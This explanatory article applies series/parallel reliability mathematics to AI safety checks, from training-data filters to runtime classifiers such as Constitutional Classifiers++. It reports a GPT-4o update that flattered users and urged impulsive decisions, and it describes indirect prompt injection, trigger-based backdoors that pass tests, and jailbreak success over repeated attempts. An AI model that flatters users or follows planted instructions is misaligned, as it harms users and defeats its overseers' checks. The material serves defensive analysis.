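# Layered safety checks in AI pipelines: when failures combine in series and when in parallel

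## The stages of an AI pipeline and the meaning of series and parallel

An AI pipeline is the sequence of steps a developer follows to make an AI model and put it to use. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, the steps fall into four stages: data curation, training, evaluation and deployment. Developers place safety checks at every stage. A check is anything meant to remove, prevent, detect or block a hazard. A hazard is something that leads to harm if no check stops it, such as dangerous knowledge, a tendency to deceive, or a user's request for help with a weapon.

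Every known check fails some of the time, so developers use several. The safety of the whole system depends on how good each check is and on how the checks combine. Reliability engineering, which predicts how often machines break down, describes such combinations with simple mathematics based on two arrangements of parts, series and parallel. The same parts can make a poor system in one arrangement and an excellent system in the other.

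### The four stages

In data curation, a developer gathers a very large body of text and chooses what the model will learn from. The typical check is a filter that removes documents on subjects such as weapons development before training. Developers can build the filter from keyword lists, classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) or models trained to recognise subtler patterns, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report on safety practice from an association of large AI developers. Knowledge that is useful for both medicine and weapons is hard to filter. A model may also develop a dangerous ability by combining information from documents that each look harmless.

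In the next stage, training, the model learns to predict text, and developers then shape how it responds to people. The typical check here is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers show it examples of such requests answered with refusals, or adjust it towards answers that people rate highly. This changes how the model responds to requests for dangerous knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in the model.

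At the evaluation stage, staff or outside experts test the model before release. They might measure whether it could give substantial help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically add safeguards if the model's abilities cross a set threshold, then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar check. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign the code must judge the risks "acceptable" before they deploy, and must reduce them first if they are not.

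During deployment, when people use the model, the typical check is a classifier, a separate program that estimates how likely live requests and replies are to be harmful. If the estimate is high enough, the system can block the reply, end the session or send the exchange to a human reviewer. Some classifiers, known as probes, work on the model's internal calculations instead of its text.

The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of convention. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an expert review with advisers from 30 countries, uses three stages: training, deployment and monitoring after deployment. It counts data filtering as part of training. The four-stage division is useful because it separates checks that do different things. A text filter and refusal training both change the model, so their effects go with it wherever it runs, at least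 until someone retrains it. A release test leaves the model unchanged and gives people grounds to release it or hold it back. A bad result may lead the developer to retrain the model, but any change to the model then comes from the retraining. A live classifier also leaves the model unchanged, and acts on single requests.

### Misses and false alarms

Any check can go wrong in two ways. It can let a hazard through, which is a miss, or it can block something harmless, which is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of the hazards reaching a check that it fails to stop. What the two errors look like depends on the stage:

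| Stage | Typical check | A miss | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Filter on training text | A harmful document stays in | A harmless document drops out |
| Training | Training to refuse | The model helps with a harmful request | The model turns down a harmless request (a false refusal) |
| Evaluation | Test before release | A dangerous model passes | A safe model stays on the shelf |
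| Deployment | Classifier on live traffic | A harmful exchange goes through | The system blocks a harmless exchange |

The figures in these rows measure different things. A filter's miss rate is a share of documents and a classifier's is a share of requests, while a release test produces one result for the whole model, and a wrong result affects every later request. A filter that catches 90% of dangerous documents does not necessarily remove 90% of the danger, because the remaining 10% may be enough for a model to learn from. Combining these figures in one formula requires first restating each as the chance of stopping the same hazard.

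### Reliability block diagrams

Engineers use a reliability block diagram to show how the parts of a system combine. Each part is a block, and lines connect the blocks between a starting point on the left and an end point on the right. A block is like a switch that is closed while the part works and open once it has failed. The system works as long as at least one path of closed switches connects the two points.

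In a series structure, all the parts sit on a single path between two end points, like the bulbs in an old string of Christmas lights, so the system fails if any part fails. In a parallel structure, each part has its own path between the end points, so the system fails only if all the parts fail.

The block diagram shows how failures combine, which can differ from the order in which the checks run. A request to a chatbot may pass through an input classifier, then a model with refusal training, then an output classifier. Harm follows only if all three miss, so they belong on parallel branches, even though Bengio and colleagues describe such safeguards as working "in sequence". Conversely, a developer who wants a model that knows about neither biological nor chemical weapons might run a text filter for each at the same time. These filters are in series because neither can make up for a miss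 by the other.

### Two formulas

For a series system, the usual calculation makes two assumptions, which NIST, the US standards institute, sets out in its engineering statistics handbook: the first failure of a part brings the system down, and each part works or fails independently of the others. Write R for a part's reliability, the probability that it works. The reliability of a series system of n parts is then the product

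R(series) = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

This is Lusser's law, named after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb during the Second World War and later on American rockets. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) credits the underlying idea to Eric Pieruschka, who reasoned that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ.

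The product falls quickly as the number of parts grows. The handbook's example is a system of 400 parts, each 99% reliable. The system works with probability 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.018, so about 982 of 1,000 such systems would fail. Lusser used this kind of reasoning to predict that a spacecraft complex enough to reach the Moon would be bound to break down, but spacecraft did reach it. The law holds for independent parts in series, but designers can improve the parts and add parallel backups for critical functions.

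A series system is usually less reliable than its weakest part. If two parts fail independently and have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8, the system's reliability is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, compared with 0.8 for the weaker part alone. Each additional imperfect part multiplies the result by another number below one. The system is as reliable as its weakest part only if the other parts never fail, or if they fail only when the weakest part also fails, which independence rules out. When the chances of failure are small, the system's chance of failure is close to their sum. For example, four independent parts that each fail 1% of the time make a series system that fails 3.9% of the time.

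For a parallel system the multiplication applies to failures. Write Q for the probability that a part fails, so that Q = 1 − R. If the parts are independent,

Q(parallel) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₙ

and the system works with probability 1 − Q(parallel). Five parallel parts, each 99% reliable, all fail together with probability 0.01⁵, which is one in ten billion. A parallel system of this kind is stronger than its strongest part, for the same reason that a series system is weaker than its weakest.

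If four parts each work 90% of the time, a system that connects them in series works with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, or 65.6%. A system that connects the same four parts in parallel fails with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, so it works 99.99% of the time. Over 10,000 trials, we would expect the series system to fail about 3,439 times and the parallel system once.

There are arrangements in between. A system may need some minimum number of its parts, and if it needs any three of the four above, it works 94.8% of the time. Many real systems mix the two structures, and engineers solve these by replacing one group of parts at a time with a single equivalent part. The Department of Defense works through a network of seven parts with reliabilities between 0.7 and 0.9:

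- A chain of two parts has a reliability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a chain of three has 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576.
- The two chains stand in parallel. Both fail with probability 0.28 × 0.424, about 0.12, so together they count as one part with a reliability of 0.88.
- A sixth part, at 0.9, follows in series and brings the figure down to 0.79.
- The seventh, at 0.7, offers a way round everything else. The system now fails with probability 0.21 × 0.3, or about 0.06, and its reliability is 0.94.

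All of these calculations assume that failures are independent. The Department of Defense considers this assumption reasonable for most practical purposes in electronics and advises using conditional probabilities where it does not hold. Safety checks on an AI model may well fail together, which would violate the assumption.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Defence in depth means using several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. The term comes from military planning, where it meant successive lines of defence instead of one strong front, and nuclear engineers and computer-security specialists adopted it. Its best-known illustration is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. Each protection is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line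 up. *Understanding the “Swiss Cheese Model” and Its Application to Patient Safety* (Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, 2022) traces the model to Reason's book *Human Error*, which explained accidents by missing or broken barriers at four levels of an organisation and its work. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) describes how the model developed over about ten years, with direct influence from the engineer John Wreathall. In AI, Bengio and colleagues print a Swiss cheese diagram whose slices are training, deployment, monitoring and the resilience of society. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and that the researcher Neel Nanda regards interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, as one layer among several.

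The picture does not define what counts as a slice. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), a framework for enforcing policies on AI systems, warns against counting an improvement to one layer as a second layer. It calls a single layer a "donut" and compares training the model to follow policy better to adding sprinkles, which may make the hole smaller but still leaves one donut. It also advises against using a model to guard itself. On this view, refusal training and a careful system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) do not provide defence in depth, because both depend on the same model behaving well.

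The picture also has no numbers, but some writers on AI have added them. *CivicShield* (2026), a seven-layer design for government chatbots, cites Reason and uses the parallel formula, in which the chance of an attack getting through is the product of the seven layers' failure probabilities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula, explicitly on the condition that the layers fail independently, and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

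Other descriptions of the same kind of stack sound more like a series. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, calls its layers complementary but says one cannot replace another. If an attacker corrupts the information an agent takes in, guardrails on the agent's actions cannot fully undo the damage, and a failure at any single point can spread through the rest of the pipeline. The survey concludes that agents need protection at most or all stages at once. Four checks that each work 90% of the time have about a one-in-three chance of failing overall if every check has to work, but a one-in-ten-thousand chance if any one of them is enough.

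## How a hazard's entry point decides the structure

The same set of checks can be parallel for one hazard and provide no backup against another, depending on the hazard's entry point, the stage at which it first appears. A check can stop only a hazard that is present when the check runs, so a hazard that appears late has fewer checks left to stop it.

A pipeline might have one check at each stage: a data filter, safety training in refusing harmful requests, an evaluation and a runtime classifier. If the raw training text includes instructions for making a nerve agent, the filter may remove them. If it doesn't, the model may still learn to refuse to repeat them. If the model repeats them anyway, the evaluation may reveal this, and the classifier may block the reply when a user asks. The user gets the instructions only if all four checks fail, so the checks are in parallel for this hazard.

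Some hazards first appear during training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to the combined effect of several changes. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. A filter on the original training text could not have caught a problem that came from the rewards, so only the later checks were left. The automated tests gave good results but did not measure flattery, and a small trial group of users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Within about two days of the full release, early use and user feedback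 had made the problem clear, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

Other hazards appear only once the model is in use. An AI agent that browses the web may open a page with hidden instructions, such as to delete the user's files or send money. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker may have written the text that morning, long after the filter and the evaluation were run. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google searched archives of the public web for such text and found that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found a page with a complete PayPal transaction, written for agents that can make payments. If the agent follows the instructions, the runtime classifier is the only check left.

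Work done at an earlier stage can still help against a late hazard if its effect lasts. For example, a developer can train a model to ignore instructions in the documents it retrieves, and this resistance then acts at deployment, alongside the classifier. A model that has learned only to refuse harmful requests from its user may not have this resistance. A check's place in the structure depends on when it acts on the hazard, which may be long after the developer built it.

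Security researchers have mapped many attacks to entry points all along the AI pipeline. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) places data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples for a model to learn from, mainly in the training stages, and prompt injection at deployment. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats end users as a separate class of attacker because they act after the developer has set the deployment controls. For *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025), Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues collected 93 threats from incident databases and published research, and found that attackers most often targeted data collection, training, testing and the running of the finished model. However, a catalogue of known threats does not show how often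 each one occurs.

### Adding up the paths

To estimate the harm from a whole pipeline, we can follow each group of hazards from its entry point to the end and add up what gets through. Write N for the number of hazards that enter at a given point and M for the joint miss rate of the checks still ahead, meaning the share of those hazards that every one of the checks misses. With k entry points,

expected harm = N₁ × M₁ + N₂ × M₂ + … + Nₖ × Mₖ

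If the checks miss independently, each M is the product of the separate miss rates, as in a parallel system. The formula treats every hazard that gets through as equally harmful, so if some are worse than others, each term needs a severity factor.

Software engineers have long used sums of this kind to predict how many bugs will remain in a finished program. In *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, Wagner (2006) multiplies the chance that a bug causes a failure in use by the chance that every detection technique misses it and by the cost of that failure. Adding these products for all bugs gives the expected future cost. Wagner also allows for bugs that spread, since one mistake in the requirements can produce several in the design and more in the code.

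*A COQUALMO-based Case Study and Derived Decision Support Scheme* (Beckhaus, Karg and colleagues, 2009) describes COQUALMO, a model for predicting bugs in software projects. It represents the process as a set of water tanks, with some pipes bringing bugs in and others taking them out. The model sorts bugs by whether they began in the requirements, the design or the code, then multiplies the number of each kind by the fractions that survive automated analysis, peer review and testing in turn. These fractions differ by kind of bug, because a technique that is good at finding coding errors may be poor at finding mistakes in the requirements.

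An AI pipeline needs separate miss rates for the same reason. Wagner assigns a miss probability of 1 to a technique that can never find a certain bug. We can do the same for a check that acts before a hazard appears. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the check drops out of that hazard's term.

### An example with four checks

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the checks miss independently. The miss rates are 0.2 for the filter, 0.2 for safety training, 0.3 for the evaluation and 0.1 for the runtime classifier. The evaluation's rate means that the developer finds and fixes seven in ten of the hazards present in the model. Ten hazards enter with the data, ten arise late in training, after the safety training, and ten arise at deployment, from planted text that the model has not learned to ignore.

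| Entry point | Hazards | Checks still ahead | Joint miss rate | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10 | All four | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0012 | 0.012 |
| Late in training | 10 | Evaluation, classifier | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Deployment | 10 | Classifier | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 30 | | | 1.312 |

The hazards that arise at deployment cause 76% of the expected harm, and those that enter with the data cause less than 1%. With the same checks in place, the total expected harm would have been 0.036 if all thirty hazards had entered with the data, and 3.0, about 83 times as much, if all thirty had arisen at deployment.

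We can also count the hazards that remain after each stage. The filter cuts the first 10 to 2, and safety training cuts those to 0.4. Another 10 then arise, bringing the total to 10.4, which the evaluation reduces to 3.12. Deployment adds 10 more, for a total of 13.12, and the classifier lets through a tenth of them, or 1.312. The filter and safety training remove most of the first 10 hazards, but they can't remove those that arise later.

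This affects which check is more worth improving. Halving the filter's miss rate from 0.2 to 0.1 prevents 0.006 expected harms. Halving the classifier's from 0.1 to 0.05 prevents 0.656, about a hundred times as much, because every hazard has to get past the classifier and only a third of them reach the filter. This comparison assumes that all harms are equal. If each hazard in the data did a thousand times as much damage as the others, perhaps because it concerned a biological weapon, the first row would contribute 12 units of harm. Halving the filter's miss rate would then prevent 6 units, nearly as much as the 6.65 prevented by halving the classifier's.

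Removing a check has a similarly uneven effect. Removing either the filter or the safety training raises the total from 1.312 to 1.36. Removing the evaluation raises it to 2.04, and removing the classifier raises it tenfold, to 13.12. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, removes the classifier because anyone can then run the model on their own computer without it. They may also retrain the model to undo the safety training, which would raise the total further.

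The tenfold rise follows from the invented miss rate of 0.1, and a weaker classifier would produce a smaller rise. A 2026 VentureBeat article on attack figures published by Anthropic reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. Within 200 attempts, prompt injection succeeded 78.6% of the time without the extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Removing the safeguards raised the success rate by a little over a third.

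The example also mixes the two structures. The pipeline causes no harm only if it stops all thirty hazards, so the hazards are in series even where the checks against each one are in parallel. The probability of stopping all thirty is 0.9988¹⁰ × 0.97¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.25. The pipeline therefore has about a 75% chance of letting at least one hazard through, even though it stops nearly 96% of them on average.

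### Hazards that return to the data

A hazard that gets through one model's pipeline can enter the next model's pipeline at an earlier point. Batzolis and colleagues draw a loop from deployment back to data, because developers collect users' feedback and train on it. An attacker who gives a live model misleading feedback can therefore affect later models.

A harmless case shows how such a loop works. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward in that training favoured answers that mentioned these creatures. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and the habit also spread to answers given without the personality. OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins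 and gremlins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It describes how reusing a model's own answers as training examples can strengthen such a habit.

The earlier models picked up the habit from a reward, so no filter on the original text could have stopped it. A model trained on their answers picks it up from the data, where a filter can catch it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. For that model, the company relied on a deployment check, an instruction in the coding tool Codex not to bring up goblins. Filtering is therefore worth more than it appears to be when calculated for a single model, because some hazards that late checks miss will end up in the training data of later models.

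### Other ways a pipeline becomes a series

Checks that guard different things are in series, like the separate filters for biological and chemical weapons. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, give privacy as another example. A company's chatbot might leak personal information that the model memorised in training, or it might fetch a document that the user isn't allowed to see. Measures against memorisation don't stop the chatbot from fetching the document, and access controls on documents don't protect a password written into the system prompt.

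Protecting every part separately may still not be enough. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a system of safe components can become unsafe when a model chains them together. An agent might have permission to read private files and to send email. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but an attacker who gets the agent to use one after the other can steal the files. The system therefore also needs a check on the combination, and that check is one more part that must work.

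A check may also depend on another part of the system working. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) discusses self-driving vehicles in which a simple, verified safety system can override the machine-learning system and order an emergency stop. This override is a backup for the machine-learning system, but it works only if the brakes do. If the safety system gives the order 99% of the time and the brakes work 95% of the time, the backup works about 94% of the time. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a design for AI agents in which the guarantees of later layers also depend on those of earlier ones.

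The dependence does more damage when one check relies on another's findings. If a developer sets up the runtime classifier to look only for the dangers that the evaluation found, anything the evaluation missed will also get past the classifier. In the worked example, the two checks together would then miss 30% of the hazards that arise late in training instead of 3%, and these hazards would cause 3 expected harms instead of 0.3. Batzolis and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the handover from a data team to model developers. The developers rely on the data team's records of where the text came from, and no outside body checks that the records are complete. Later testing cannot fully make up for incomplete records.

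Repeated exposure also creates a series. An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, while the defence has to hold every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.001 of getting past the check, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% over 10 attempts, 9.5% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. Adding a second, independent check of the same quality in parallel reduces the chance per attempt to one in a million and the chance over 1,000 attempts to 0.1%.

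Tests on real models show that risk grows with repeated attempts, but more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan for one, ten and 100 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for newer models. The table compares these figures, and those for Opus 4.6, with the figures expected if attempts were independent.

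| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Success within n attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |

Attempts may not be independent because some targets are much harder than others. If half the scenarios in a test were impossible to attack successfully, no number of attempts could raise the success rate above 50%. The success rate for one attempt is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker. Developers have to measure that risk separately, and not all of them publish both results. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic's for Opus 4.8 reported results for several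 numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score.

An attack's chance of success also varies with the task and the model. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts. In July 2026, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 2.0% of the time within fifteen attempts, a lower rate than they achieved against GPT-5.6 Sol with a single attempt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a large improvement, but an agent in wide use will open far more than 129 pages.

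### When a later stage can recover from an earlier fault

The worked example assumes that all four checks work at full strength against a hazard in the data, but the later checks may not be able to detect a problem that began much earlier. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model through its training data and that appear only in response to a certain trigger. A backdoored model may pass the standard tests because none of them contains the trigger. If neither the evaluation nor the classifier can detect such a hazard, both have a miss rate of 1, and ten such hazards cause 0.4 expected harms instead of 0.012. Batzolis and colleagues also argue that deployment controls alone can seldom repair a compromise introduced while the model was being built.

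An experiment on a different kind of pipeline suggests what a later stage needs to recover from an earlier fault. In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents solve maths problems in four steps: extracting the facts, setting up the calculation, computing the answer and formatting it. Each agent after the first received only the previous agent's output. The researchers put a false step and a wrong answer into the first agent's output and measured retention, which is accuracy with the fault divided by accuracy without it. They then repeated the test, this time also giving the later agents the original problem. They used 120 problems and four openly available models.

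| Model | Retention without the original problem | Retention with it at all three later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 37% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 71% |
| Phi-4 | 23% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 96% |

An agent that receives only the previous agent's output has nothing to check it against, so one fault at the start usually ruins the answer, as in a series. Giving the agent the original problem as well provides a second route to the answer. Most of the benefit came from the first agent to receive the problem again. On Qwen3-14B, supplying it to that agent alone raised retention to 76% and added about 60 tokens (word fragments) per problem to a pipeline that used over 900. Llama's figures are less informative because it solved only 20% of the problems even without the fault, which had no detectable effect on it.

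Bu and colleagues also checked whether the longer prompt was responsible. They replaced the problem's words with blanks, which removed the content but kept the length about the same. On Qwen3-14B, accuracy under the fault was 22% of the fault-free level when all the words were blank and 69% when all were visible. Giving the agents a full record of earlier outputs was no substitute for the problem, because that record contained the fault.

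The result most relevant to safety checks comes from an exploratory test in which the researchers added an agent to inspect the others' work. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector had the original problem than when it did not. On both Qwen models, the inspector without the problem did not change the outcome of any item. On the other two models, it lowered accuracy by 19 and 13 points when there was no fault to find. An extra check that lacks the right information can therefore be useless as a backup and still produce false alarms.

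By the same reasoning, a runtime classifier should do better if it receives the user's request and the agent's sources as well as the final reply. But Bu and colleagues tested a fixed arithmetic error, and the original problem was always sound. In a prompt injection attack, the original material includes the attacker's text, so a check that rereads it may read the same planted instructions that misled the agent.

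## Veto, escalation and combined scores: how the wiring of checks matters

Adding a check can catch more hazards, but it can also block more harmless cases. The balance depends on the rule that combines the checks' verdicts into one decision. The same pair of checks can miss 1% of hazards under one common rule and 19% under another.

### Veto and escalation

Under a veto rule, the system blocks a case if any check flags it. A hazard gets through only if every check misses it, so the checks are in parallel for misses. They are in series for false alarms, because any one check can wrongly block a harmless case.

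Under an escalation rule, a later check examines only what an earlier one flagged, and the system blocks a case only if both flag it. This swaps the series and parallel structures of the veto rule. A hazard gets through if either check misses it, but the system blocks a harmless case only if both checks wrongly flag it. Doctors face the same choice when they combine two tests for a disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the two rules "believe the positive" and "believe the negative".

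Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of hazards and object to 5% of harmless cases, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Hazards missed | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 5% |
| Veto | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% |
| Escalation | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |

Harmful requests are usually rare, so false alarms can outnumber the harmful requests caught. If 100 requests in 100,000 are harmful, the veto rule misses one of them but blocks about 9,740 harmless requests. The escalation rule misses 19 and blocks about 250 harmless ones.

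A veto refuses more harmless prompts as checks are added. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a veto over seven safeguards refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts. Even a third check can lower accuracy. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier in which extra signals can override a "safe" verdict. It measures accuracy with F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that really were harmful. Average F1 on five benchmarks rose from 87.0 out of 100 with the basic check to 87.7 with a second, then fell to 87.3 with a third, which added more false alarms than catches.

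Each rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and only the reduction depends heavily on the checks being independent. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives limits on the increase that hold however the tests are related. False alarms under a veto never exceed the sum of the separate rates, here 10%, and misses under escalation never exceed 20%. Independent checks are already close to those limits. The reduction can disappear if the checks make the same errors. If both miss exactly the same hazards, a veto still misses 10%, and if they object to exactly the same harmless cases, escalation still blocks 5%.

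Designers can avoid most of the extra misses from escalation by making the early check very sensitive. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes this practice in HIV testing, where a highly sensitive test comes first and a more specific one then confirms the positives. The confirming test can be expensive because few people need it.

For example, an early check might miss only 1% of hazards but flag 10% of harmless cases. With the error rates used above, the later check alone would miss 10% of hazards and block 5% of harmless cases. Together, the two checks miss 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 10.9% of hazards and block 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of harmless cases. Escalation cuts false alarms to a tenth but slightly increases misses, and the more resource-intensive later check runs on only about a tenth of the traffic. Some developers filter training text in two steps for the same reason.

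### Votes and weighted scores

A majority vote is a compromise between the two rules. With three independent checks of the same quality, a system that blocks when at least two flag a case misses 2.8% of hazards and blocks 0.7% of harmless cases, both lower than for a single check. Blocking when any one check flags a case would miss 0.1% of hazards and block 14.3% of harmless cases, while requiring all three to flag it would miss 27.1% of hazards and block almost no harmless cases.

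Industrial plants use such votes to decide when to shut down machinery. According to Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*, requiring two contacts out of two to operate reduces needless shutdowns but doubles the chance of failing to act in an emergency. The contacts are wired in parallel, but they act as a series for failures to act, because either one failing prevents the shutdown. Gas turbines and compressors commonly use two-out-of-three voting instead.

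A majority vote counts every check equally, even if one is much more accurate than the others. The Chair–Varshney rule, which engineers use to combine reports from several sensors, gives each verdict a weight based on the check's error rates. Write m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate. In the form given in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), the total changes by

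log((1 − m)/f) for an objection, and log(m/(1 − f)) for a pass.

The system blocks the case if the total exceeds a threshold, which depends on how common hazards are and how serious each kind of error is. With m = 0.1 and f = 0.05, an objection adds 2.89 and a pass subtracts 2.25. Two objections total 5.78, one objection and one pass total 0.64, and two passes total −4.50. A threshold between −4.50 and 0.64 therefore gives each check a veto, while one between 0.64 and 5.78 means the system blocks the case only if both checks object.

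Whether a veto is worth its false alarms depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one request in a thousand is harmful, an objection from only one of the two checks raises the odds of harm from 1:999 to about 1.9:999. Blocking the request then makes sense only if a miss is more than about 530 times as bad as a false alarm. If both checks object, a miss needs to be only about three times as bad.

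The Chair–Varshney rule is optimal if the checks err independently and their error rates are known. However, *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) points out that it is optimal only for the information that the yes-or-no verdicts retain. A classifier that is 51% sure of harm and one that is 99% sure both count as one objection. Combining their scores before deciding preserves this difference.

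Combined scores don't always help. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) reports a test at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, in which five language models judged 929 prompts, 159 of them attacks. The researchers turned each verdict and its stated confidence into a score between 0 and 1, then searched for the best weights and threshold. The best single judge had an F1 of 0.880 (1 is perfect), the best pair 0.896 and the best group of three 0.901. Only two of the ten groups of three beat the best pair within them, and all five groups of four did worse than the best group of three within them.

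Le and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting signals. Another likely cause is the small number of attacks. Giving the extra judge a weight of zero would have reproduced the smaller group's result, so the search may have fitted the weights too closely to the examples it used.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has combined escalation and weighted scores in the system that guards some of its Claude models. The original version, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from written rules about what a model may help with. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the system in three steps.

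They began by judging each reply together with its prompt. A reply such as "yes, use twice as much" could be about sugar in a cake or an ingredient of a weapon, and a classifier that reads only replies can't tell which. One that reads only prompts can miss harm too, because an unclear prompt may turn out to be harmful only when the model answers it. Combining the two with a veto doesn't help if neither has the information it needs. The inspecting agent in Bu and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness when it lacked the original problem.

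The new "exchange classifier" reads the prompt, then assesses the reply in that context as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to break both this system and their own version of the older pair. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found less than half as many of these vulnerabilities per query with the exchange classifier, even though it replaced two checks with one. However, it cost 50% more to run.

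The second step used escalation to reduce compute. A classifier about a third of the size screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to the larger one. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to referring a request to a manager. A flag from the small classifier leads to a closer look instead of a refusal, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Updating the larger classifier accounted for a factor of three, and escalation and other changes accounted for the rest. The small classifier used about 77% of the remaining compute because it ran on all traffic.

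In the third step, a linear probe replaced the small classifier. The probe adds up numbers that the guarded model already produces as it processes text, using learned weights, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one of Google's Gemma models needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the probe's output over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it.

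When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the stronger classifier, and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's and classifier's scores are both logits, which are positive when harm is more likely than not. Combining them differs from a strict escalation rule because the probe's score still counts after the probe escalates a case. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.3. A system with a blocking threshold of zero would block the exchange, although the classifier alone would have passed it.

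Anthropic ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges passed. The system used about an eighth as much computation as two classifiers in sequence and a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier.

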